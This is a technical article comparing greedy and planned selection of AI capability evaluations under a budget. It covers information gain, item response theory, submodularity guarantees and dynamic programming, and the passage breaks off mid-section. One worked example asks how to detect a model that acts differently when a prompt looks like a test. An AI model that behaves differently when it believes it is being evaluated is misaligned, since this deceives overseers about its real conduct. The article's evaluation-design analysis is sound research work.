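# Choosing AI capability evaluations under a budget: one at a time or as a planned sequence

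## The choice an evaluator faces and how information is measured

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can or will do. It may be a single exam question, a set of programming jobs that the system works on alone for hours, or a study in which human volunteers attempt a task with the system's help. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups all run such evaluations, and much now depends on the results. The funder Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments" in its 2025 call for research proposals on the subject. Under such a commitment, a developer agrees in advance to take some costly step, such as pausing training or improving security, if its system reaches a stated capability threshold. Someone must then evaluate the system to find out whether it has reached that threshold.

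An evaluator has a budget of money, staff time, days and tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models) to spend before results are due. For example, an evaluator might have $20,000 and a long list of candidate tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for running one AI agent once through several well-known benchmarks. PaperBench, which asks the agent to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, costs about $5,500, and GAIA, a set of questions for a web-browsing assistant, costs up to $2,829. The evaluator can run all three once and have roughly $2,200 left.

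Running GAIA eight times at the top price would cost more than the whole budget. Repeated runs matter because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service benchmark, according to the same article, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents are scored on consistency over eight runs.

Some of those prices are based on OpenAI's o1 models, which are now old, but newer figures support much the same conclusion. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive world models from video, reports that running nine methods on its 222 problems cost about $9,700 in model fees and took 1,044 hours of agent time and 286 hours on a graphics processor. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each cost about $14 per problem. GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per problem and had the second-highest score, so more expensive runs did not always score higher.

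Larger surveys of agents cost more. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They note that a single benchmark can take weeks if the runs go one after another. Before they built shared software, setting up one benchmark could also take a person-week. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that one agent's pass through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. With costs this far apart, the evaluator has to decide whether an expensive test is worth running when a cheap one may bear on the same question.

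Trimming every test until all of them fit the budget can leave some tests too short to be informative. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a report on experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person. Tasks of a minute take thousands of tokens, tasks of an hour take millions, and tasks of a week take billions. No model that the institute tested could finish one simulated cyberattack, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, on less than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator caps the run at 5 million and the agent fails, the evaluator learns very little, since a capable agent would have failed too.

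A single run can be inexpensive, but the total grows with the number of runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run under a limit of 50 million tokens, with a maximum below $60. At that average, running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000. Evaluators are also short of time, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that fast release cycles leave them fewer days to run longer tests.

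### Belief, entropy and expected information gain

To compare a $10 test with a $9,500 one, the evaluator needs a common measure of the information each would provide. The standard measure starts from the evaluator's uncertainty.

The evaluator wants to learn a quantity, θ. It could be a number, such as the system's level of skill at finding software flaws, or the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the system can carry out a certain attack unaided. The evaluator's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each result, the evaluator updates this belief using Bayes' rule and starts the next test from the updated belief.

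*Entropy*, written H, measures how spread out the belief is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. An even yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer the evaluator knows for certain has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of a test t is the average amount by which its result should lower the entropy:

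EIG(t) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result of t)]

The E stands for an average over the test's possible results, each weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks it is. This average lets the evaluator score a test before running it.

If an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system can carry out the attack, the entropy of that belief is 1 bit. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, leaves the evaluator 90% confident in its result. The entropy of a 90–10 split is 0.47 bits, so the test is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time leaves a 60–40 split, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it is worth 0.03 bits. The value falls much more steeply than the accuracy because guessing would already be right half the time, and the weaker test is only slightly better than guessing.

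The value of a test also depends on what the evaluator believes beforehand. Suppose the evaluator starts out 95% sure that the system *cannot* carry out the attack. The entropy is then 0.29 bits, and the 90% test is worth only about 0.12 bits. A negative result is by far the more likely outcome and would change the evaluator's belief little. A positive result would raise the probability of the capability from 5% to about 32% and the entropy to 0.91 bits, leaving the evaluator better informed but less certain.

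*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, explains that a result lowers entropy on average, but not necessarily in every case. The expected reduction is never negative, and it is zero only when the result is statistically independent of θ.

The survey also gives an equivalent formula that is often easier to think with:

EIG(t) = H(result of t) − H(result of t | θ)

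The gain is how unpredictable the result is now, minus how unpredictable it would be if the evaluator knew θ. Two kinds of test therefore provide little information. If every current model passes a test, its result is predictable and the first term is close to zero. If a test is mostly noise, its result is unpredictable, but it would be almost as unpredictable to an evaluator who knew θ, so the two terms nearly cancel. The 60% test above is close to this second case, because 0.97 bits of the one bit of uncertainty in its result are noise.

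The measure comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, whose *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the choice of experiments. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. This is a real restriction for an evaluator, because a bit of information counts the same whether or not it could change anyone's mind about releasing a model.

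### A fixed set, greedy selection and a planned sequence

Spending a whole budget is a different problem from scoring a single test, and researchers in experimental design distinguish three ways to do it.

The simplest approach is to pick a *fixed set* of tests in advance, run all of them, and look at the results at the end. Statisticians call this batch or open-loop design. Evaluators produce most benchmark scores this way, choosing the number of tasks and repeats before the run begins. They can choose tests that complement one another, but they can't adjust the set in response to a surprising result. If the first ten results of a hundred answer the question, the evaluator still runs the other ninety. AISI built its optstop tool to reduce this waste.

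In *greedy selection*, also called myopic selection, the evaluator chooses one test at a time. It computes the expected information gain of every test it could run next, runs the one with the highest gain, updates its belief, and repeats.

To plan a *planned sequence*, the evaluator considers the whole remaining budget from the start. The evaluator looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives the next test, or the decision to stop, for every possible record of results so far. The evaluator judges a policy by how much they expect to have learned in total when the budget runs out. A good policy may therefore begin with a test that yields little information if it leads to better tests later.

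Greedy selection and full planning differ in their *lookahead horizon*, the number of future steps that the rule takes into account. Greedy selection looks one step ahead, and a full plan looks to the end of the budget, so the two rules coincide when there is money for only one more test. Under both, the evaluator can respond to results rather than follow a fixed schedule. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) makes explicit that greedy selection is a form of sequential design and produces a policy. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, class both as closed-loop methods, in which each result feeds into the next choice.

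The greedy evaluator and the planner measure information the same way. Huan and colleagues show that the total expected gain of any policy, from first belief to last, equals the sum of the expected gains at each step. Both evaluators try to make this sum large. The greedy evaluator chooses the test with the largest expected gain at each step, while the planner accepts a smaller gain at one step if doing so raises the gains at other steps by more. Whether this ever increases the total depends on how much the current choice affects the gains available from later tests. It also depends on how many tests are left, so a good policy may choose different tests for the same belief early and late in the budget.

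With ten candidate pass-or-fail tests and money for three, there are 120 possible fixed sets. A greedy evaluator computes ten scores, then nine, then eight, for 27 in all. A planner chooses among policies, each of which specifies a first test, a second test for each of the two possible results, and a third for each of the four possible histories of results. That gives 10 × 9² × 8⁴ policies, or about 3.3 million. The planner can search without trying them all, but the number of possible histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

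### Information from a single question

Many evaluations are long lists of questions, and the evaluator has to choose which one to ask the system next. Computerized adaptive testing, the method behind exams such as the GRE, has addressed this problem for decades, and researchers have recently begun to use it on AI models. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop, which in its standard form selects questions greedily: estimate the test-taker's ability from the answers so far, pick the most informative question for someone of that ability, record the answer, and repeat until a stopping rule ends the test.

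The loop needs a model of how ability and difficulty produce right and wrong answers. *Item response theory* supplies one. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success, p, is one half. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply p rises as ability passes difficulty. A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

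How much an answer sharpens the estimate of θ is its *Fisher information*. For a right-or-wrong answer this equals the squared slope of p with respect to θ, divided by p(1 − p). The slope in the two-parameter model is a·p(1 − p), so the formula reduces to

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

With a = 1, a question that the system has an even chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one that it has a 90% chance of answering correctly provides 0.09. Information adds up across questions, and the variance of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the total. An evaluator would need about 45 of the even-chance questions, or 124 of the easier ones, to reduce the standard error to 0.3 on the ability scale. Discrimination (a) matters even more because information is proportional to its square, so doubling a has the same effect as asking four times as many questions at the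 same p.

Fisher information and expected information gain rank questions almost identically once the belief about ability is fairly narrow. The expected gain from one question is then roughly v/2 times its Fisher information, where v is the variance of the belief and the gain is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Early in a test, Fisher information and expected information gain can lead to different choices of question. Fisher information is calculated at the current ability estimate, which may be badly off. If the evaluator thinks θ is 0 and picks a question with b = 0, but the system's true ability is 3, the question provides 0.045 units of information instead of 0.25. Zhuang and colleagues describe a remedy that averages over a range of abilities around the estimate, wide at first and narrower as answers accumulate. Expected information gain has a similar protection because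 it averages over the evaluator's whole belief about θ.

All of this assumes that the test-taker's ability stays constant during the test and that someone has already estimated a and b for each question from other test-takers' answers. AISI warns that a new or safety-critical benchmark may not have such a calibrated question bank.

There are three positions on how an evaluator should use these tools. The first is that it should choose tests greedily, one step at a time. Tests usually show diminishing returns (each adds no more after other tests than it would have added before them), and greedy choice then comes close to the best plan with a small fraction of the computation. The second is that the evaluator should look for a policy over the whole budget, because some early steps are valuable mainly for what they make possible later. It can do this by dynamic programming (solving the last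 step first and working backwards) or an approximation to it. The third is that how far ahead the evaluator looks matters less than its choice of θ, the thing it sets out to learn, because that choice does more to determine which tests are worth running.

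## The case for choosing one evaluation at a time

The argument for greedy selection starts from the overlap between tests. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can troubleshoot a dangerous chemical synthesis, and has two chemistry tests, each correct 90% of the time. Either test alone provides 0.53 bits of information. If their errors are independent, running both provides 0.74 bits, so the second adds only 0.21. If the second test is a reworded copy of the first and has the same errors, it adds almost nothing.

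Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*. Let f(A) be the value of running a set of tests A, such as its expected information gain. Then f is submodular if, for every set A, every larger set B that contains A, and every test t outside B,

f(A ∪ {t}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {t}) − f(B)

In the chemistry example, A is empty, B contains the first test and t is the second. With independent mistakes, the left side is 0.53 and the right side is 0.21. The argument also requires f to be *monotone*, meaning that an extra test never lowers it. Expected information gain is always monotone.

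It does not always meet the first one. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (Sankaran, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2015) gives a sufficient condition, which is that one test's result would not help someone who already knew θ to predict another's. Then the second term of the formula H(result of t) − H(result of t | θ) stays the same whatever the evaluator has already run. The first term can only fall, on average, as the evaluator has more results to predict from, so the gain falls too. The reworded copy violates the condition but does no harm, because its gain falls even faster, while other violations do more damage.

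### Why greedy selection comes close to the best set

The best-known guarantee for greedy selection dates from 1978, and Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, credit it to Nemhauser and colleagues. Its basic form assumes that all tests cost the same and that the evaluator chooses k of them before seeing any results. OPT is the value of the best set of k tests, and Aᵢ is the set of the evaluator's first i greedy picks. The proof has three steps.

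1. If the evaluator added the whole best set to Aᵢ, the total would be at least OPT, because extra tests never lower f.
2. Imagine adding those k tests one at a time. By diminishing returns, each adds no more than it would add to Aᵢ right now. The immediate gains of the k tests must therefore sum to at least OPT − f(Aᵢ), the remaining gap.
3. If k numbers sum to at least the gap, one of them is at least 1/k of it. The greedy evaluator picks the largest immediate gain on offer, so the next pick gains at least that much.

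In symbols,

f(Aᵢ₊₁) − f(Aᵢ) ≥ (OPT − f(Aᵢ)) / k

Each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap that was there before. The gap starts at OPT, so after k picks

f(Aₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] · OPT

The guarantee is 70% of the best possible value for three tests and 65% for ten. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

A small example shows how greedy selection loses value. An evaluator wants to learn about six equally important skills and has the budget for two tests. One test covers skills 1 to 3, another covers skills 4 to 6, and a mixed test covers skills 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy evaluator picks the mixed test first because it covers the most skills, and either remaining test then adds only one more. This gives a total of five skills, while the first two tests together would have covered all six. Five skills is 83% of the best possible value, above the 75% that greedy selection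 is guaranteed to reach with two picks.

The evaluator can use more computation to improve the guarantee by trying every possible first pick, continuing greedily from each, and keeping the best result. By the formula derived in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978), this raises the guarantee for three tests from 70% to 83%. The paper also proves that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

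The evaluator can often calculate a much better figure for a specific case. Suppose three greedy picks have an expected gain of 0.80 bits, and no remaining test would add more than 0.05. By the second step of the proof, no set of three tests can be worth more than 0.80 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.95 bits. The evaluator therefore knows, without searching for the best set, that the greedy set is within 16% of it.

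### Choosing each test after seeing the last result

So far the evaluator has chosen the whole set in advance. Golovin and Krause extend the guarantee to policies, which can use earlier results to choose the next test. They call a measure of value *adaptive submodular* if a test's expected gain never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. If the measure is also monotone in the corresponding sense, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the expected value of any policy with the same number of tests, including one that plans the whole budget from the start.

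By the same theorem, an evaluator who chooses tests greedily and runs twice as many as the planner gets at least 86% of the planner's value. If errors in estimating gains sometimes lead the evaluator to pick a test with only half the largest available gain, the guarantee for equal numbers of tests falls from 63% to 39%.

Expected information gain, however, is not adaptive submodular, even when the tests make independent mistakes. For the evaluator who was 95% sure that a system *cannot* carry out an attack, a test with 90% accuracy was worth about 0.12 bits. After a positive result, a second test of the same quality is worth 0.47 bits. The first result has made further testing about four times as valuable, which is incompatible with adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause's theorem therefore does not cover an evaluator who chooses each test to maximise information gain, and the case for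 doing so needs other results.

One such result applies when tests have no noise. Suppose the evaluator has a list of possible *capability profiles*, each of which fixes the result of every test, and wants to find the true one at the lowest expected cost. Each result rules out the profiles that disagree with it. With pass-or-fail tests of equal cost, the greedy evaluator picks the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. This both maximises information gain and rules out the most probability on average. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, state the bound as

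greedy cost ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) × lowest possible cost

where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely profile. For 100 equally likely profiles the factor is 5.6. Even the best policy needs an average of at least 6.6 pass-or-fail tests, because that is the entropy in bits. If it needs seven, the bound permits the greedy evaluator to use 39, so the guarantee is loose.

Its exact form is also in some doubt. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, report that the original proof of Golovin and Krause's general cost bound was flawed. Golovin and Krause's revised proof gives the square of the original factor, which is 31 for the same 100 profiles. Other proofs, specific to identification, still give a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_min. Esfandiari and colleagues also prove a general logarithmic bound, but it depends on the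 number of candidate tests too.

A looser guarantee is still useful because a planner can't get a much better one. Golovin and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose cost is guaranteed to be within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of profiles, so researchers don't expect an efficient method to exist.

Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, argue that these generic bounds are often too loose to explain why greedy selection works well in practice. Their explanation is that real collections of tests usually contain one whose result is hard to predict. If, at every stage, the evaluator can find a test with a probability of passing between ½ − δ and ½ + δ, the greedy evaluator needs on average at most

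H(θ) / h(½ + δ)

tests to identify the profile, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p. For 100 equally likely profiles, a test between 10% and 90% at every stage guarantees an average of at most 14.2 tests. A test between 30% and 70% brings this down to 7.5, close to the minimum of 6.6. On two image-recognition datasets, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that such tests were available throughout, with δ at 0.22 and 0.17.

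They also allow for noise by subtracting the entropy of the error rate from the denominator. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, the 7.5 tests become about 16. The bound suggests that an evaluator gains a lot from a question bank with a wide range of difficulties. It is useless if every current system fails all the available tests, because δ is then close to ½ and the denominator is close to zero.

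### Tests with different costs

When tests differ in cost, the natural greedy rule is to pick the one with the largest expected gain per unit of cost. This works well if the evaluator keeps paying for tests until the question is settled, and the identification bound above is stated for this rule with tests of unequal cost. But the rule does not account for a problem that arises when the budget is fixed.

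Suppose the budget is 10. One test costs 1 and has an expected gain of 0.1, or 0.1 per unit of cost. Another costs 10 and has an expected gain of 0.9, or 0.09 per unit. An evaluator who chooses by gain per unit picks the cheaper test, can no longer afford the other with the remaining 9, and ends up with a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Lowering the cheaper test's cost while keeping its gain per unit the same can make the final gain an arbitrarily small fraction of 0.9. An evaluator with exactly $9,500 left faces the same problem when choosing between a single $10 run and a full pass through PaperBench.

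Ignoring cost is no better. If the alternative to the expensive test is ten separate tests that each cost 1 and add 0.5, an evaluator who looks only at gain picks the expensive test and gets 0.9 instead of 5.

The standard fix is to compare the set that the gain-per-cost rule would select with the best single test that fits the budget, then run whichever has the larger expected value. For fixed sets with diminishing returns, this guarantees at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best value possible within the budget.

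The proof follows the earlier one. Every pick closes a share of the gap at least equal to its share of the budget, until the rule selects a test that no longer fits. Including that test anyway would exceed the budget and bring the value to at least 63% of the best. By diminishing returns, this value is at most the value of the earlier picks plus that of the excluded test alone, so one of the two must be worth at least half of the 63%. In the example, the repaired rule chooses the expensive test and loses no value.

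This bound covers sets chosen in advance. An evaluator who adapts to results would have to estimate the expected value of the whole greedy policy to make the same comparison, which takes more work than scoring the next test.

### Practical advantages

The saving in computation grows quickly with the number of candidates. Choosing ten tests from 100 one at a time takes 955 scores, whereas there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten and many more policies. Each score can still be hard to compute. *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024) points out that mutual information has an exact formula when all the quantities are jointly normal, but is otherwise hard to estimate, especially for many results at once. Planning a sequence requires far more of these estimates.

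Diminishing returns can reduce the work further. If a test's gain never rises, its score from an earlier round is an upper limit on its score now. The evaluator can skip recalculating the score of any test whose old score is below the best new one. Golovin and Krause tried this on two sensor-selection problems and found it between 4 and 40 times faster than recalculating every score.

Greedy choices are also easier to explain. An evaluator can justify each one with a table of the candidates' current expected gains and costs, which an outside reviewer can recalculate. The first step of a long plan is harder to defend because its value may depend on hundreds of forecasts about results that never occur.

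After a surprise, the greedy evaluator updates the belief and scores the tests again. A full policy also responds to results, but only to those its designer included. If a test turns out to be broken, or a developer replaces the system halfway through, the planner has to plan again. If the deadline moves up and testing stops after six of ten tests, the greedy sequence still has its guarantee relative to the best six, while a plan for ten may have left its most informative tests until last.

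Testing one at a time is slow. If each test takes a week, ten tests take ten weeks, even if the evaluator has the staff to run them side by side. Esfandiari and colleagues partly address this with a policy that runs tests in batches, updates between batches, and still comes arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee under adaptive submodularity. The number of batches grows only with the product of the logarithms of the number of candidate tests and the number chosen. They also prove that some waiting is unavoidable, because no policy can guarantee a fixed share of the best value with substantially fewer batches than the logarithm of the number of candidates.

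People use greedy selection well beyond the cases the theorems cover. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) applies it to a problem close to the evaluator's, choosing the best of several AI models when labelled examples are scarce. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) acknowledges that the theory depends on specific assumptions about the data but finds that the greedy rule performs well on many real datasets.

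### Noisy results and yes-or-no targets

Real evaluations are noisy, and the evaluator often needs only a coarse answer, such as whether a system is above a capability threshold. Golovin and colleagues show that these two problems have the same structure. If exactly one test result will be wrong and the evaluator doesn't know which, the evaluator can replace each profile with a group of copies, one for each possible error. Each copy specifies every result exactly, so no noise remains, and the evaluator needs to find only the right group. A threshold also divides the profiles into groups, one on each side, and again the evaluator needs to find only the right group.

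Greedy selection can then waste many tests. Suppose there are 100 equally likely profiles, of which only profile 100 is above the threshold, and 100 tests, each of which only the profile with the same number would pass. Test 100 alone shows whether the threshold is exceeded. But all the tests are initially equally informative about the full profile, so an evaluator who maximises that information may run them in order from test 1, which takes about 50 tests on average.

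Maximising information about the threshold question instead works in this example, because test 100 then has by far the largest gain. But Golovin and colleagues construct other cases in which this rule costs on the order of n/log n times the minimum, where n is the number of profiles. It fails there because some tests provide much more information together than the sum of what they provide separately.

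Their solution keeps the greedy procedure but changes what it maximises. The method, equivalence class edge cutting (EC²), draws a line between every two profiles on opposite sides of the threshold. Each line's weight is the product of the two profiles' probabilities. A test result cuts a line if it rules out at least one of the two profiles. The evaluator picks the test that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and stops when no lines remain.

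The example has 99 lines, all ending at profile 100. Test 100 cuts all of them whatever its result, since a pass rules out the other 99 profiles and a fail rules out profile 100. Test 1 cuts all 99 lines if the system passes, which has a probability of 1%, and only one line otherwise. It therefore cuts about two lines on average, so the evaluator chooses test 100.

Unlike information gain, the weight cut is adaptive submodular. Golovin and colleagues use this to prove that EC² costs at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the minimum, or about 10 times for 100 equally likely profiles. Their proof relies on the general cost theorem that Golovin and Krause later had to revise, so this exact factor is also in doubt, though Esfandiari and colleagues' result still gives a logarithmic bound. Noise makes the factor much larger. If each of 20 tests independently gives a wrong result 10% of the time, the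 least likely copy of a profile can have a probability as low as 10⁻²², and the factor exceeds 100. EC² seems to do better in practice than these bounds suggest. In experiments on distinguishing economic theories of how people make risky choices, a fast approximation of it typically outperformed greedy information gain.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain provides close to the maximum information under noise that satisfies a "separability" condition. This holds even for persistent noise, where repeating a test only repeats its error. If the separability is too small, the greedy evaluator fails to pick informative tests. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, describe the setting more simply as one where the results must be independent of one another given the quantity the evaluator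 wants to learn.

An evaluator who estimates a single ability with item response theory already assumes that, given the system's ability, its answer to one question does not help to predict its answer to the next. The equivalent assumption can fail when an evaluator is deciding whether to approve a release, because many different capability profiles can justify the same decision to hold back a system. Chen and colleagues use the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. Test results are independent given the patient's condition, but not given the right treatment, because several conditions can call for the same one. Chen and colleagues warn that greedy information gain can perform arbitrarily badly in such cases.

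They extend EC² to this setting with a method called ECED. A simpler extension, which allows for noisy results rarely ruling a profile out entirely, would reduce the weight of each line in proportion to how unlikely the result was under the profiles at its ends. This can favour useless tests. In their example, with three profiles of probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a test that amounts to a coin toss scores 0.18, while a noiseless and useful test scores 0.112. The coin toss scores higher because any particular result of it is fairly unlikely under every profile, so all the weights fall without distinguishing between the profiles. ECED reduces a profile's weight only if the result was not the most likely one for that profile, and it subtracts a correction so that a coin toss scores zero. For pass-or-fail tests with independent noise, they prove that the number of tests ECED needs exceeds that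 of the best policy with a somewhat lower error rate by at most a factor that depends on the noise and on squared logarithms.

All these results assume that a test reveals something about the system or its circumstances without changing them. Golovin and Krause say their theory does not directly address choices that alter the underlying state. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee results close to the best policy's in general when a problem lacks adaptive submodularity. The shortfall can grow almost in proportion to the number of candidate tests. This limit applies to both planning and greedy methods, so a guarantee in such a case requires a problem that is small enough to solve exactly or has some other structure to exploit.

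## The case for planning a whole sequence

Greedy selection, which chooses one test at a time, has strong guarantees when tests overlap. But some tests complement each other, and an evaluator using greedy selection may never run them because each appears worthless on its own.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model acts differently when a prompt looks like a test. Call this question D, with yes and no equally likely. In run X, the evaluator makes a borderline request in a prompt that looks like a test and records whether the model complies. In run Y, the evaluator makes the same request in an ordinary prompt. The evaluator doesn't know how strict the model is, so in either run alone, compliance and refusal are equally likely, whatever the answer to D. The answer is yes if the two outcomes differ and no if they match.

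X alone provides no information about D. Its result has an entropy of 1 bit, and would still have 1 bit if the evaluator knew D, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of Y alone. But once the evaluator has run X, the result of Y determines D, so the two runs together provide 1 bit.

The evaluator could instead give the model a questionnaire about its own behaviour, which yields the right answer to D 60% of the time and provides 0.03 bits of information. With a budget of two tests, the greedy evaluator picks a questionnaire first because X and Y each have an expected gain of zero. That is still true after the first questionnaire, so the evaluator picks a second. If the errors of the two questionnaires are independent, they provide 0.06 bits in total. They agree 52% of the time, which leaves the evaluator 69% sure of the answer. When they disagree, the odds are even again. Overall,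 the greedy evaluator is still right only 60% of the time, while an evaluator who plans to run X and then Y is always right.

A larger budget doesn't solve the problem, because the greedy evaluator keeps choosing questionnaires as long as any remain. It has to run about 40 before it is right 90% of the time.

The example violates diminishing returns because Y adds no information on its own but adds a full bit once X is in the set. It also fails the sufficient condition for submodularity, because X and D together determine Y. The planner's advantage comes entirely from looking ahead, since choosing both runs in advance would work as well as adapting to results.

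The gain from X doesn't have to be exactly zero. Suppose models that react to tests refuse 60% of borderline requests in test-like prompts, while other models refuse 50%. X alone then provides 0.007 bits, still less than a questionnaire. Inconsistent behaviour matters more. If each run shows the model's usual behaviour only 90% of the time, comparing the two runs gives the right answer 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits. The pair provides more information than two questionnaires as long as each run shows the usual behaviour more than about 76% of the time.

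Another risk of the plan is that an evaluator who has to stop after X will have learned nothing about D. Even so, the evaluator should start with X unless the chance of being unable to run the second test is above 97%.

### Solving the problem backwards

*Dynamic programming* finds such plans systematically by starting from the last test. Let V(belief, b) be the expected value of the best policy for an evaluator who holds a given belief and has a budget of b left. Then

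V(belief, b) = max over affordable tests t of E[V(updated belief, b − cost of t)]

When testing ends, V equals a terminal value, R(belief), which measures how good it is to finish with that belief. R could be the number of bits learned about D or the expected value of the decision that follows. If the evaluator can stop early, the maximum also includes the option of stopping and receiving R. A greedy evaluator in effect uses the same formula with R in place of V on the right-hand side, as if the next test were always the last.

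In the example, each test costs 1, the budget is 2, and R is the number of bits learned about D. The planner starts by finding the best second test to follow each possible first test.

| First test | Bits after one test | Best second test | Bits after two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | Y | 1 |
| Y | 0 | X | 1 |
| Questionnaire | 0.03 | Another questionnaire | 0.06 |

The planner then starts with the test that has the highest figure in the last column, which is X or Y, while the greedy evaluator chooses by the second column.

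The belief in this recursion has to be a joint belief about D and both behaviours, and in general about anything that affects how informative later tests will be. After X, the odds on D are still even, but the evaluator now knows how the model behaves in a test-like prompt. An evaluator who tracked only the probability of D would treat this position as identical to the starting one, and so would calculate that X has no value.

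This makes the calculation expensive. If all tests are pass-or-fail and the evaluator runs each at most once, the belief after k of n tests depends on which tests the evaluator ran and how each came out. There are

C(n, k) × 2ᵏ

such records, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. With three tests from ten, there are 960 possible final records, or 1,161 including those from earlier steps. This is far fewer than the 3.3 million policies, because dynamic programming solves each position once and reuses the answer. With ten tests from 20, there are 189 million final records. With 20 from 40, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, and a computer that processed a million per second would need more than 4,000 years. Tests with more possible results make the growth faster. If each test has five possible scores, choosing three from ten leads to 15,000 final records instead of 960.

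Some problems are much smaller than these counts suggest because many records lead to the same belief. An evaluator who repeats one pass-or-fail test 20 times, with independent errors, needs to know only the number of passes, so only 21 final beliefs are possible.

### Tests that change a decision only together

An evaluator who has to make a decision may care more about the quality of that decision than about how many bits of information the evaluations provide. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that improvements in decision quality need not show diminishing returns, even when information gain does.

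In their example, restated for AI evaluation, an evaluator must say whether a system is above or below a threshold, or decline to give a verdict. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. A correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and declining scores 0. Each of two tests is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. After one test, a verdict has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, no better than declining. After two tests, the evaluator gives a verdict only if the tests agree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the expected score is 9/16 − 3/16 = 0.375, even though either test alone adds nothing.

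Information gain does diminish in this example, from 0.19 bits for the first test to 0.14 for the second. An evaluator who greedily maximises information would therefore run both tests, while one who greedily maximises the value of the decision would have no reason to run either. Similarly, the second questionnaire about D does not make the evaluator's answer more accurate, but a third would raise the accuracy from 60% to 65%.

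Nelson, Meder and Jones, in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, describe the same problem in medicine. Under a well-known rule, doctors should not order a test if no result could change the treatment. But two such tests together may raise the probability of a disease enough to make treatment worthwhile.

They also work through a case where planning one more step reverses the order of two tests. The task is to decide which of two places a biological sample came from, and the prior odds are 70–30. One gene test raises the expected accuracy from 70% to 78.6%. The other has no immediate effect on accuracy because neither result would change the best guess. With two specimens, however, starting with the first test and continuing to choose greedily for accuracy gives an expected accuracy of 84.6%, while using the second test on both specimens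 gives 87.1%. Choosing greedily for information gain instead of accuracy leads to the better plan in this case.

This seems to be common. Nelson and colleagues simulated about 4.4 million random problems with two hypotheses and two noisy kinds of test. The aim was to be as accurate as possible after two tests. Choosing greedily for accuracy failed to identify the best first test in 7.0% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for greedy information gain. Some of the argument for planning is therefore an argument against greedily maximising the final goal, and switching to information gain takes less computation than planning.

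### When an exact plan is feasible

Exact planning is practical if the unknown quantities form a *chain*, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of 40 successive versions of a model, saved during training, have a certain capability. Suppose also that the versions form a chain and that a test reveals exactly whether a version has the capability. Once the evaluator has tested version 20, the results for versions 1 to 19 no longer help to predict those for versions 21 to 40. The evaluator can therefore plan the tests for short stretches of the chain separately and combine the plans.

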